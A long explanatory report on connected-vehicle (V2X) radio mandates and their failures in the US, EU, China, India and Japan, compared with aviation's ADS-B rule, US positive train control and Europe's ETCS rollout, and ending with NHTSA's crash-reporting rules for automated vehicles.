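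Carmakers have been reluctant to rely on these broadcasts. The Utah Department of Transportation's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2025) describes a two-year attempt to reassure them. The department worked with a consortium of carmakers and with SCMS Manager, an organisation that sets policy for message credentials. They built tools to check signal messages against a technical standard, and tried using laser scans of the road to check the maps. An intersection's credential would show that it had passed, so a car could distinguish it from an untested one.

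The team planned to verify a whole corridor and tested State Route 224 near Park City, Utah, which already had radios. The corridor did not pass. Its intersections were very close to passing in the last round, but the remaining obstacles were outside the team's control. The team dropped tests on two other corridors, partly because of trouble with firmware updates on one make of controller and partly because it expected similar results. Utah is among the most experienced states in this field, and most of the roughly 300,000 signalised intersections in the United States have no radio to verify.

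### Two radios and one band

Direct messages between vehicles and roadside equipment use radio frequencies around 5.9 GHz. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set this band aside for them in 1999, but uptake was slow, and Automotive World (2024) notes that some had started calling vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication "zombie tech".

One reason was a contest between two kinds of radio. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), whose European version is called ITS-G5, is based on Wi-Fi. Each radio listens for a gap and then transmits. Cellular V2X (C-V2X) comes from mobile phone technology, but its radios can communicate directly with each other without a phone mast. They share a common clock and reserve regular time slots. The two systems can carry the same messages, but neither can decode the other's transmissions, so a car with only DSRC can't communicate with a car that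 has only C-V2X.

In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi, kept 30 for road messages and chose C-V2X as the technology for them. The trade association ITS America and the state highway officials challenged the decision in court and lost in 2022. ITS America (2023) later listed the order, which had come after two decades of waiting, among the developments that "set the stage for a national deployment".

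The order left the technical rules for later. Until the FCC wrote them, anyone who wanted to use C-V2X needed a waiver. The FCC had granted 50 waivers by April 2024 and issued the final rules that November. Verizon's *V2X the opportunity is now* explains that the rules let organisations with waivers keep their systems unchanged and gave DSRC users two years to shut theirs down. That period is ending about now, and any city that bought DSRC has had to replace it.

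The Transportation Department had supported vehicle-to-infrastructure communication throughout, but it could only give the FCC test data and ask for a decision. A national road authority without power over radio spectrum would have to do the same.

### The adoption arithmetic

A V2X radio is useless if nothing else nearby has one. Suppose a share *p* of vehicles and a share *q* of intersections have radios, and vehicles meet each other and arrive at intersections at random. Both sides need a radio to exchange messages, so messaging works in *p*² of encounters between vehicles and *pq* of arrivals at intersections. If 20% of vehicles and 25% of intersections have radios, those shares are 4% and 5%.

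| Vehicles with a radio | Vehicle to vehicle | Vehicle to intersection, 25% equipped | Vehicle to intersection, 85% equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16% | 1% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 4% | 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 81% | 22.5% | 76.5% |

The main argument for a mandate is that the first buyers pay the full price of the radio and get almost nothing for it, because most of the benefit depends on what other people buy later. Cities have the same problem, since a roadside unit can't help cars that have no receiver. Carmakers told the Utah project that they were holding back because they did not trust the data, there were too few validated intersections, and the FCC had not finished its rules. The FCC has since finished them.

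A mandate on new cars also works slowly. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and keep about 290 million on the road, so each year's sales equal about 5.5% of the fleet. If every new vehicle had a radio, 20% of the fleet would have one in a little under four years and 50% in about nine. The rest would take much longer, because the average American car is nearly 13 years old and many last more than 20 years.

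Encounters aren't really random, because a city can start with its busiest junctions, so that the first 25% of intersections equipped handle well over 25% of traffic. It can also equip all its ambulances in a year or two. A regulator could require radios in every robotaxi, which would make *p* equal to 1 for that fleet. With 25% of intersections equipped, those cars would receive signal messages at 25% of the junctions they reached, even if no private car had a radio.

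### The American and European attempts

In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, NHTSA proposed a mandate that would have required new cars and light trucks to carry DSRC radios. The requirement would have phased in from 2021 and covered all new vehicles in those classes by 2023. NHTSA estimated the cost at $135 to $301 per vehicle, or $2.2 billion to $5 billion a year.

Its estimate of the benefits, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) repeats, covered two warnings, one for cross traffic at junctions and one for oncoming traffic during a left turn. Once fully in place, the warnings could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes a year, saving 987 to 1,366 lives and $55 billion to $74 billion. The lowest estimated benefit is 11 times the highest estimated cost.

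The costs would have started at once, but the full benefits were about three decades away. The proposal required carmakers to install the radios but not the warning software, so NHTSA had to assume that they would add it and that drivers would heed the warnings. The proposal also required nothing of cities, so traffic signals would have been no better equipped than before. If the schedule had held, a little under 30% of American light vehicles would have radios by now, and about one encounter in twelve would be between two equipped vehicles.

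The Trump administration let the proposal drop, according to LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk*. The department did not formally withdraw it until November 2023, under President Biden, because the rule would have required carmakers to install DSRC radios, which the FCC was phasing out of the band.

The European Union's attempt failed over the same choice of radio. In March 2019 the European Commission adopted a delegated act, a detailed rule that becomes law unless the Parliament or the member states object. The act would have made ITS-G5, which is based on Wi-Fi, the common standard for short-range road messages, but it would not have required anyone to install a radio. Volkswagen favoured Wi-Fi, while BMW and the telecoms companies wanted room for cellular. The Parliament let the act through in April, but 21 of the 28 governments voted to block it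 in July.

A regulator can't avoid this problem by requiring a function, such as "warn the driver of cross traffic", and leaving the radio to the manufacturer. That works for brakes, which don't need to be compatible with another car's, but V2X radios have to be compatible, so someone has to choose one. Choosing early risks picking the one that loses. South Korea tested both kinds and took years to settle on the cellular one, in December 2023, but it did not have to withdraw a mandate.

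### American targets and progress

Since the withdrawal, the United States has relied on targets and grants. The department's 2024 plan expressly creates no mandate or dedicated funding. Electronic Design's *Navigating the Road to Safer Intersections* (2024) describes an earlier draft that aimed for vehicle-to-infrastructure communication at 25% of signalised intersections by 2026. The final August 2024 version allows more time.

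| Target | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | All |
| Signalised intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| All US intersections | None set | 40% | 75% |
| Vehicles able to use the 5.9 GHz band | Two carmakers committed | Five models | Six carmakers, 20 models |

Some states have made progress. The Utah Department of Transportation's *UDOT expands smart technology across snowplows on key winter routes* (2026) reports that the state was equipping nearly 1,275 signalised intersections and 259 snowplows in February 2026. Deseret News' *Utah receives $20M to expand technology that may drastically change traffic* (2024) reported that a federal grant was meant to bring the Salt Lake area up to the 25% target. According to an undated METRO Magazine report, Georgia had connected more than 1,200 signalised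 intersections, with over 700 further sites ready and a ten-year programme to equip every signal on its state routes.

Together, the Utah and Georgia figures come to about 1% of the country's signalised intersections. The plan promised a way to track progress nationally, but the published figures come mostly from individual projects. They count intersections where the equipment is still on order along with those where it already works.

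Utah's money came from a $60 million federal programme that also pays for sites in Arizona and Texas. Each site had to show that its system worked before it could receive funds for the next phase. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) says that Texas held its demonstration in July and Utah in August, and that Arizona's Maricopa County was due to hold its own later in the year. Maricopa plans to connect 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, with 400 buses, emergency vehicles and trucks, according to Transport Topics' *DOT Safety Plan Promotes Wireless Communications on Roadways*.

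Carmakers' own vehicles took part in the Texas and Utah demonstrations. This goes further than retrofitting radios, but a demonstration car is still far from a production model. Most of the vehicles in these programmes belong to public fleets, presumably because a transit agency or highway department can order radios for its buses and ploughs without waiting for a carmaker.

National deployment is less expensive than it might seem. 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First “Day One Deployment District”* (2025) cites an estimate of $6.5 billion, or about $20,000 for each of 300,000 to 330,000 signalised intersections. The figure may be too low, because 5GAA is an association of carmakers and telecoms companies that promotes C-V2X. Maintenance may be harder to fund, because a city has to keep the maps, firmware and credentials up to date for as long as cars rely on them.

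The newest federal funding supports the sharing of highway safety data, which fits the new strategy's preference for digital information over roadside equipment. In November 2026 the department announced $20 million for its Great American Digital Corridors programme, and FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026) reports that the money can cover all of a project's eligible costs.

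### China, India and the other approaches

China has built the most road equipment. Its model, vehicle-road-cloud integration, gives the road a larger role than the American one does. The Nanjing city government's three-year plan, *南京市“车路云一体化”建设三年规划*, calls for a city-wide cloud platform, C-V2X coverage throughout the area and sensors at the main junctions. If a roadside camera detects a cyclist behind a bus and the roadside unit broadcasts the cyclist's position, an approaching car needs a receiver but the cyclist needs no equipment. The encounter therefore counts under *p* × *q* instead of *p*², even though the hazard is another road user.

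By early 2026 China had more than 11,000 roadside units and had built systems in 20 pilot cities, but few new cars were equipped to communicate with them. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026) reports that carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with C-V2X as standard in the first half of the year, or 4.03% of the market. At that pace, new sales add about 0.2 percentage points a year to the share of all Chinese vehicles with a C-V2X radio. According to 环球网, an industry alliance had hoped that more than 50% of new cars would have C-V2X by the end of 2026.

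An executive at a C-V2X supplier told 范 that carmakers doubt a C-V2X radio will sell cars as well as a big screen does. He has an interest in saying so, but his explanation fits carmakers' financial incentives. The national C-V2X standards were only recommendations, so no carmaker had to pay for a feature that its customers would hardly notice.

China's government is now moving to make C-V2X mandatory. A draft standard published in July 2026 would require new commercial coaches and trucks to have factory-fitted C-V2X, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that work on a wider mandate had begun, with dozens of organisations taking part. China's new-car assessment programme is also adding C-V2X tests for its 2027 ratings. *China C-V2X* (2026), by the research firm TechInsights, forecasts that about 25% of vehicles will have the technology by 2030,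 but only if mandates are introduced.

Even where cars and roads are connected, the data they share mostly does not control braking yet. Li Keqiang, the Tsinghua University engineer who leads the national research centre for connected vehicles, expected the cloud data to reach drivers through apps and dashboard displays in 2026 and to be part of the driving systems in 2027. Other specialists complained to 环球网 about high construction costs, data that was hard to use, and cities building according to different ideas of what the system was.

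India may be the first country to require V2X in all new motor vehicles. NDTV's *How New Vehicles Will Get Crash Warnings With V2V Technology From 2028* describes a draft rule for two-wheelers, three-wheelers, cars, buses and trucks. From October 2027, any vehicle with a vehicle-to-vehicle system would have to meet a common standard, and from October 2028 every new vehicle would need one. The telecoms department removed the licensing requirement for the band in June 2026, so India settled the spectrum before the mandate, the reverse of the order in the United States. 5GAA (2026) welcomed the rule's aim during the consultation. The dates could still change. Like NHTSA's proposal, the rule covers vehicles but not traffic signals.

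In Japan, Toyota has sold cars since 2015 that exchange messages with each other and with some junctions at 760 MHz. Signals at this frequency bend around buildings better than those at 5.9 GHz, but almost no other country uses it for this purpose. Japan is now working on C-V2X standards as well. It has also tested automated trucks in a night-time priority lane on part of the Shin-Tomei expressway, where roadside equipment helps them with merging traffic and warns of hazards ahead. The expressway is a sensible place to start because a single road operator controls both the lane and the equipment.

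In Europe, Volkswagen put ITS-G5 radios in mass-market cars from 2019 onward, and C-Roads, a joint programme of governments and road operators, has installed more than 2,000 compatible roadside stations. After the 2019 vote, the EU stopped favouring one type of radio. According to 范, the big German carmakers, including Volkswagen, have since chosen C-V2X as their next step, which would leave cars on European roads with two incompatible types of radio. A revised EU directive from 2023 concentrates on information, obliging governments to publish data such as speed limits and road closures in digital form, on a timetable that runs for several years.

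### What trials have measured

The clearest results concern delay. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buses Equipped with V2X Transit Signal Priority Technology Completed Their Routes* (2026) reports that on Route 850 in and around Provo, Utah, buses with radios that could request signal priority finished their routes an average of 2.3 minutes faster than buses without them. This is better evidence than a simulation because it compares buses on a working route. The buses gain time because signals change in their favour, which may make side-street traffic wait longer. If every robotaxi could make the same request, the advantage would disappear. The department's *Verify Overall System Functionality and Hardware Compatibility* (2026), from the same project, advises agencies to check that their hardware works together before they install it.

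Evidence on safety is more limited. A pilot in Tampa, Florida, put DSRC radios in about a thousand private cars and some buses and streetcars. According to the 2024 federal plan, the pilot's pedestrian warnings prevented an estimated 21 potential crashes. That number depends on a judgment about what drivers would have done without the warnings.

A trial of this size was very unlikely to detect a change in real crashes. A thousand American cars have roughly 40 police-reported crashes a year in total, and only a few of those would happen at a junction with a radio. A convincing result would require a much larger fleet or many years of data.

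When the rain was heaviest at the Texas demonstration in July, drivers approaching the junction could barely see the signals, but the system kept reporting their colour, warning of possible red-light violations and detecting pedestrians. This unplanned test took place on a single afternoon, at a prepared site with staff on hand, but it supports the claim that the radio works when drivers and cameras have trouble seeing the signals, as they also do when a lorry is in the way.

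### Whether automated vehicles need the messages

The strongest evidence against a mandate is that driverless cars already operate without one. Waymo's cars have driven their driverless miles on roads where very few traffic signals transmit messages. Their developers had good reason not to rely on such messages, because a car that needed them could operate almost nowhere. A cross-industry group convened by ITS America (2021) likewise said that automated vehicles were being designed for existing roads, so public money should go first to improvements that also help human drivers.

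McKinney and colleagues, by contrast, list infrastructure as a prerequisite for widespread commercial deployment. Waymo's record makes that claim hard to defend, at least for robotaxis in American cities. But cars that can operate without messages might still do better with them in three situations.

The strongest argument for direct radio is that it can warn a car about hazards its cameras cannot detect, such as a cyclist behind a parked lorry or a car about to run a red light from behind a building. The warning has to arrive within a fraction of a second, which favours a direct link over the mobile network. An automated car needs warnings about human drivers who are about to run a light, but gains little from warnings about its own driving if it already obeys signals. Detecting those human drivers requires a radio in their cars or a sensor at the junction, and a mandate that covered only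 automated vehicles would provide neither.

Information about failed signals, by contrast, stays useful for minutes or hours. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power cut across much of San Francisco in December 2025, treating them as all-way stops. But some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what the cars were detecting, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up and cars stood still in traffic. An official notice listing the dark junctions, sent over the mobile network, might have resolved many of those requests automatically.

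Roadworks are similar. The three Waymo cars that entered the closure near Burlingame could in principle have received its boundaries in advance, but only if the contractor had published the correct lanes on time and updated them whenever the crew moved the cones. A closure that appears in the data a day late doesn't help, and one that stays there after the crew has gone diverts traffic unnecessarily.

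A national authority could share information about signal failures and roadworks without waiting for radios at 300,000 intersections. It could require cities and contractors to publish the information in one format, and automated fleets to receive it over the connections they already use to reach their remote staff. Every robotaxi could have it within months, with no change to private cars. Fast warnings about hidden road users would still need direct radio, and most of their benefit would go to human drivers, the group covered by NHTSA's 2017 estimate. The case for a mandate on all new cars therefore depends mainly on how long people will keep driving. According to Fischer's summary of its strategy, the department expects human-driven and automated vehicles to share the road for a long time. That may be long enough for a mandate to be worthwhile even if it reaches only 5.5% of the fleet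 a year.

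## How aviation and rail made safety equipment compulsory

Aviation and rail regulators have also faced the problem that caused the V2X mandates to fail, that the equipment does little for its buyer until others have it too. American regulators overcame this problem for both aircraft and trains in 2020. The European Union began making a common train control system compulsory in 1996, and by the end of 2024 the system covered about a tenth of the EU's main rail network.

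### Position broadcasts from aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, introduced its aircraft tracking rule because of the limits of radar, not in response to a crash. A radar antenna has to rotate, so controllers receive a new position only every 5 to 12 seconds, and mountains block the beam. With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), each aircraft determines its own position by satellite and transmits it about once a second. The final rule (FAA, 2010) gave owners nearly ten years, until 1 January 2020, to comply with the requirements for ADS-B Out, the transmitting half of the system. The FAA expected the change to help controllers handle more traffic.

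An aircraft must carry ADS-B Out around major airports, above 10,000 feet with minor exceptions, and in most other controlled airspace. Owners can still fly without it at low altitude over much of the countryside.

The rule requires a reported position to be accurate to within 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) and no more than two seconds old. On a road, 93 metres is the width of about 25 traffic lanes, so aviation had a much easier positioning problem. The equipment must also meet one of two technical standards, and the FAA added newer versions of these in 2023.

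The two standards use different radio frequencies, and a receiver for one cannot pick up the other. The same incompatibility helped to defeat the American and European plans for V2X, but the FAA did not have to choose a single standard. Its ground stations receive both kinds of broadcast and retransmit each on the other frequency. A roadside unit could do the same for two kinds of car radio, though only at junctions where a unit was installed.

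Aircraft owners paid for their own equipment, usually a few thousand dollars for a small aircraft. The FAA paid for the ground network of more than 600 stations, which a single contractor completed in 2014, so the first owners to comply already had a working system to broadcast to. The FAA also offered a $500 rebate for up to 20,000 small aircraft. This was at most a fifth of those that needed equipment, since the FAA had estimated that 100,000 to 160,000 general aviation aircraft (roughly everything except airliners and military aircraft) would need it, according to General Aviation News (2015). Owners claimed only about half of the rebates in the first year, and the FAA had to reopen the scheme in 2018.

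Some owners resented paying for a device that mainly helped other people. A contributor to General Aviation News' *Is your plane ADS-B equipped* (2018) asked why the FAA required aircraft to transmit but not to receive, if the system was so important for safety. Many owners voluntarily bought receivers, known as ADS-B In, which show pilots nearby traffic and free weather reports. Monthly flights with one common type of receiver rose from about 194,000 in December 2017 to 585,000 in July 2019, according to figures presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Part of that rise is seasonal, because small aircraft fly more in summer.

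The FAA kept its deadline, although many owners put off installing the equipment. Only 61,101 aircraft had it in August 2018. The rate of equipage then rose by 69% between 2018 and 2019, according to a government letter cited in Carey's *U.S. Aircraft ADS-B Equipage Rates Increase As Deadline Nears*. The main concession was for satellite receivers that sometimes fell short of the required performance. Owners could keep using them until the end of 2024 where the FAA had backup surveillance. The business aviation association NBAA (2019) stressed that this did not extend the deadline.

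NBAA (2020) reported that another 21,175 aircraft gained the equipment in roughly the first five months after the deadline. An FAA filing put the number of general aviation aircraft still without it at about 57,000 in May 2020. If the fleet that needed it was at the top of the FAA's earlier range, about 64% had complied by then. Five years after the deadline, uAvionix estimated from FAA data in *Harnessing the Shifting Landscape of ADS-B Equipage* that 20,000 to 30,000 aircraft were still unequipped. The company makes the equipment and has a commercial interest in selling it to these owners, but it describes their aircraft as flying low in uncontrolled airspace. Most of the owners are therefore probably not breaking the rule, and compliance where the rule applies is presumably much higher than 64%.

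The sanction is easy to apply. The pilot of an unequipped aircraft must ask air traffic control for permission at least an hour before the flight, and controllers can refuse because of workload or weather, according to Duncan Aviation's *Statement of Policy for Authorizations to Operators of Aircraft* (2019). This is workable for an owner who rarely visits a busy airport, but not for an airline. The FAA also analyses the broadcasts, so it can find poorly performing equipment without waiting for an inspection.

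### Positive train control in the United States

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages. The National Transportation Safety Board had called for years for technology that would stop a train in this situation. Within five weeks of the crash, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act and the president signed it.

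The Act required positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals. It defined PTC by the events the system had to prevent, which METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020) lists as collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. A computer on the locomotive stores a map of the track, receives signals and temporary limits by radio, and continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the engineer ignores a warning, the computer applies the brakes.

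Because the system was defined by its functions, each railroad could have ended up with a different product. That would have been unworkable, because American railroads routinely run trains on each other's tracks, and the visiting railroad's locomotive (the tenant) has to obey instructions from the railroad that owns the track (the host). The big freight railroads settled on one design, but Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, already had another on its busy line between Washington and Boston, so some locomotives have to carry both.

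Congress had not set aside any radio spectrum. The freight railroads formed a joint company to buy licences around 220 MHz, while commuter railroads had to find their own in large cities, where little spectrum was for sale. In 2013, while another part of the federal government was enforcing the deadline for the equipment, the Federal Communications Commission stopped railroads from putting up antenna poles for about a year, until they had a workable way to check for damage to historic and tribal sites.

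The railroads paid most of the cost, which the industry estimates at around $15 billion, or about $260,000 per mile of route. Federal grants and loans came to about $3.4 billion and went mostly to passenger railroads.

Almost no railroads were ready as the 2015 deadline approached. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on 1 January 2016, because running those trains without PTC would be illegal. Two months before the deadline, Congress gave way and moved it to the end of 2018, with extensions to 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that almost all of the 42 railroads then under the mandate received the extra two years. At the end of 2019 it found that most were in the final stages of implementing PTC, but that problems with software and suppliers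 were getting worse as the 2020 deadline approached.

People died during the delay in bringing positive train control (PTC) into use. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice that speed and derailed, killing three passengers. PTC was not yet working on that stretch of track.

The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the rail safety regulator, reported that railroads still had to activate positive train control (PTC) on about 223 miles at the end of September 2020. On 29 December it announced that PTC was running on all 57,536 required miles and that it had certified every host railroad's system. The mandate by then covered 41 railroads: seven large freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five smaller freight lines (AASHTO Journal, *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*). The railroads themselves reported that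 their systems worked together.

It is unclear whether PTC was worth $15 billion. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rules in 2010, it estimated that costs over 20 years would be about 20 times the safety benefits. Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020) notes that the Safety Board believed PTC could have prevented numerous fatal crashes. The crashes on the Board's list, however, killed roughly 300 people in half a century, or six a year. NHTSA expected V2X radios in cars to save far more lives, with benefits well above the costs, but its proposal to require them never became law. Congress probably chose the trains, despite PTC's lower estimated value, because 25 people died together at Chatsworth, whereas car crashes kill about 100 Americans a day in separate places.

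### The European Train Control System

Europe's national railways developed around 30 signalling systems that do not work together. A Eurostar train has to carry six to eight of them, according to *The Economic Burden of Non-Standardisation of ERTMS in European Railways* (2026), a paper from EIM, an association of companies that run railway tracks. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is meant to replace all the national systems. Beacons on the track, or a radio link, send distance and speed limits to a computer on the train, which brakes if the driver exceeds either limit. ETCS is the main part of a programme called the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS).

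The EU adopted the system to create a single railway market. A 1996 directive made it compulsory on high-speed lines, and a 2001 directive extended the requirement to conventional lines. The European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017) found that nobody had worked out the total cost beforehand. The European Commission began to estimate it only in 2015, and only for the main corridors. Later rules required ETCS in most new trains, with an exception for regional traffic. Even so, 54% of new locomotives entering service between 2015 and 2019 lacked it, according to the railway companies' association CER (2024).

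The EU published a common specification for the European Train Control System (ETCS), yet Europe now has more than 150 national variants. They arise when a country's track company buys a system and writes its existing operating rules into the contract. The supplier builds to the contract, often leaving out parts of the common specification, and the national safety authority may then add its own conditions. A train that works with one country's variant may need new software and tests before it can cross the border.

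Track companies, suppliers and the Commission disagree about who is most to blame for the cost of fitting ETCS. A Commission study found that the average price of fitting it to an existing vehicle doubled from €450,000 to €900,000 between 2018 and 2022, and listed limited competition among suppliers as one cause. According to the account that accompanies Jackson (2026), in *Co-operation is key to rapid deployment*, the suppliers call this unjustified, point to at least seven active competitors and blame their customers' extra requirements. Their account is more believable because EIM, which represents some of those customers, concedes that their national rules are a large part of the problem. But both explanations can be true, because competition is still limited if only one or two suppliers are willing to build a particular country's variant. EIM reports that some German and Swiss tenders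 using a common interface attracted four qualified bidders instead of the usual one or two. Results in Britain and Sweden were more mixed.

New versions of ETCS have created further costs for those who installed it early. The Austrian Court of Audit's *Swiftly putting a single European rail system on track* (2026) found that Austria's state railway had to refit some trains already equipped with ETCS so they would work with the equipment on the track. It also found five finished installations standing idle because the ministry was unsure which approvals the law required.

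Track companies pay for equipment on the line and train companies for equipment on board. Extrapolating from costs in Denmark and the Netherlands, the European Court of Auditors estimated that the main corridors alone could cost up to €80 billion by 2030. The EU earmarked about €4 billion between 2007 and 2020, or about 5% of that. A train company gains little from equipping its trains until the tracks it uses have ETCS. In Poland, the auditors found new trains with ETCS that could use it on only 218 of the 3,763 kilometres in the country's main corridors.

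The deadlines have slipped repeatedly. A 2009 plan called for 10,000 kilometres of equipped track by the end of 2015 and 25,000 by the end of 2020, but a year after the first deadline only about 4,100 kilometres were in operation. In 2017 the Commission postponed the targets but kept 2030 as the deadline for the whole core network.

| At the end of 2024 | With ETCS | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
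| Core network, due 2030 | 10,600 km | 62,960 km | 17% |
| Whole trans-European network, due 2050 | 12,400 km | About 124,000 km | 10% |
| Trains and locomotives | 8,730 | About 45,060 | 19% |

On current plans, about half of the core network will have ETCS by 2030, according to Railway PRO's *ERTMS deployment in EU Member States remains very slow*. Equipping the trains may take longer, because owners have no plans to equip 22,737 vehicles, just over half of the fleet, as Railway PRO's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU* reports. If trains were assigned to tracks at random, with 19% of trains and 10% of tracks equipped, both would have ETCS only about 2% of the time. Trains aren't assigned at random, but Poland's new trains show that the match can also be worse than chance.

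Train companies can wait because the old systems still work. Of the six countries the auditors visited, only Denmark had decided to remove its national system and run most of its network on ETCS alone. The Commission has little leverage over the others. It can ask a government to explain serious delays on the core network and then consult that government, but the European Court of Auditors' *EU transport infrastructure* (2026) found that it had done so only once since 2020, over a project in France.

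ETCS works well where a railway installs it completely. On a busy Swiss line, it helped cut the journey between Zurich and Bern by 15 minutes and let trains run 110 seconds apart. Countries outside Europe have found it easier to introduce, generally because a single company was building a new line with no older signalling to accommodate.

The Commission's director of land transport, Kristian Schmidt, told a railway conference in April 2026 that the "fragmented bottom up approach" would no longer work. In his slides, he proposed a label for products with no national peculiarities, a faster approval route and a common template for contracts (Schmidt, 2026, *ERA ERTMS Conference Opening*). Products with the label would have a better chance of EU funding. CER (2026) wants a single programme manager under the Commission. These ideas are sensible, but they would have saved far more money if adopted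 before the 150 variants existed.

### What roads lack

The table compares the scale of these systems with American roads. Figures for aviation and American rail are for about 2020.

| System | Operators | Vehicles | Who controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | About 700,000 licensed pilots | Over 100,000 | The FAA |
| US railroads under the PTC mandate | 41 railroads | Roughly 20,000 locomotives and driving cars | Mostly the same railroads |
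| EU railways | Hundreds of train companies | About 45,000 | Usually one main track company per country |
| US roads, all vehicles | About 240 million licensed drivers | About 290 million | 50 states and thousands of local governments |
| US robotaxis | A handful of companies | Several thousand | The same states and local governments |

General aviation resembles private motoring. Its aircraft belong to many different people, including hobbyists with old machines and little money to spare, and the FAA still persuaded most owners to buy a new radio. But pilots have to train for their licences and keep up with rule changes, and a mechanic must inspect nearly every private aircraft at least once a year, which is a convenient time to install new equipment. Most American states don't require regular safety inspections of private cars.

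There is also no one who controls which cars enter the road, whereas an air traffic controller can turn away an unequipped aircraft and a dispatcher can hold a train. A state could refuse to renew the registration of cars without a V2X radio, but many people would then be unable to get to work, and the legislature would probably back down faster than Congress did in 2015. A $500 rebate for every existing vehicle would cost $145 billion.

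Road regulators usually avoid making owners retrofit their cars by putting the duty on manufacturers of new ones. There are only a few dozen manufacturers, and they can't sell a car that breaks the rule, so compliance is rarely a problem. The drawback is that the equipment spreads slowly, because old cars stay on the road for years. The FAA could not have used this method, since new aircraft add only about 1% a year to the general aviation fleet, so it had to make existing owners retrofit.

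A few companies run robotaxis from depots with their own technicians, and in states such as California these companies need permits that a regulator can suspend. On the vehicle side, an equipment mandate for robotaxis would therefore be more like the one for positive train control (PTC) than like a mandate for private cars, and considerably easier to carry out than PTC was, because there are fewer vehicles and all of them are new.

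Infrastructure is still a problem because robotaxi companies don't own the traffic signals. A permit condition could put a receiver in every robotaxi within a year, but the cars, like the Polish trains, could be left without the infrastructure to use their equipment. The FAA avoided this by finishing its ground stations six years before the deadline for equipping aircraft. A national road authority would have no ground network and, in the United States, could not simply order cities to build one.

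### What roads can copy

The kind of sanction matters as much as its severity. Stopping every passenger train without PTC would have hurt the public more than the railroads, and the railroads knew it. The FAA's sanction was more believable because it was smaller. An owner who did not comply lost access to certain airspace but could still fly elsewhere. A road authority could similarly tie a duty to particular roads, for example by allowing automated vehicles on freeways only if they receive official data on lane closures. California's order against Waymo in November was similar in one respect, since it closed the freeways to the company but left the rest of its service running.

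A mandate also needs a standard that stays valid. American cities that bought DSRC radios had to replace them after the Federal Communications Commission changed its rules, much as Austria's railway had to refit its trains. The FAA protected early buyers better by fixing the required performance in 2010 and continuing to accept the older standards when it approved newer equipment in 2023. Software changes far more often in automated vehicles than in aircraft, so a road authority would have to fix the format and accuracy of the messages but let companies change how their vehicles respond.

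Funding should go to those who have to pay for equipment but don't benefit from it. For roads, that is mostly the cities, since a robotaxi company can afford a receiver and benefits from having one. The money would need to cover years of upkeep as well as installation. If the authority pays only for equipment that meets the common standard, funding also gives it influence over cities that it could not otherwise have. The European Commission is now considering this restriction for railways, after three decades in which EU money went to many national variants.

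Certifying each product separately does not show that different makers' products work together. Suppose ten makes of automated vehicle have to communicate with ten makes of signal controller. Testing every pair would take 100 tests, and any software update would mean repeating ten of them. Testing each product against one reference system would take only 20 tests, and an update would mean repeating one, although some faults will still appear only when two real products are used together. Utah's attempt to verify its intersections was a small version of this. But a reference system saves work only if there is just one, so the authority would have to turn down a city that wanted its own version, even if the city had a good local reason.

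## Compulsory crash reporting for automated vehicles

A duty to report crashes is easier to impose than a duty to fit equipment, because it requires nothing from cities or private car owners. The United States has had a reporting duty since June 2021, when NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, and NHTSA publishes most of the information they submit.

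### From the road to the public table

In September 2026, a Tesla Model Y driving itself near a work zone in Dallas with two riders aboard went over a pothole at about 29 mph. One rider alleged that they had sought medical care. The federal record, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, lists the event as a crash with an "other fixed object" and a minor injury with hospitalisation.

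NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash broadly, as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Even hitting a pothole can therefore be reportable. A vehicle also counts as involved if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's impact, so a robotaxi that stops abruptly and makes two other cars collide can have a reportable crash even if it is undamaged. The crash has to happen on a public road, with the driving system engaged during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back to a person a second before impact.

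A company has five calendar days to report a crash to NHTSA if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed. The company must report less serious crashes of automated vehicles by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. It does not have to report a crash in which a human driver hits its stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage. Companies do not have to file monthly reports for Level 2 systems.

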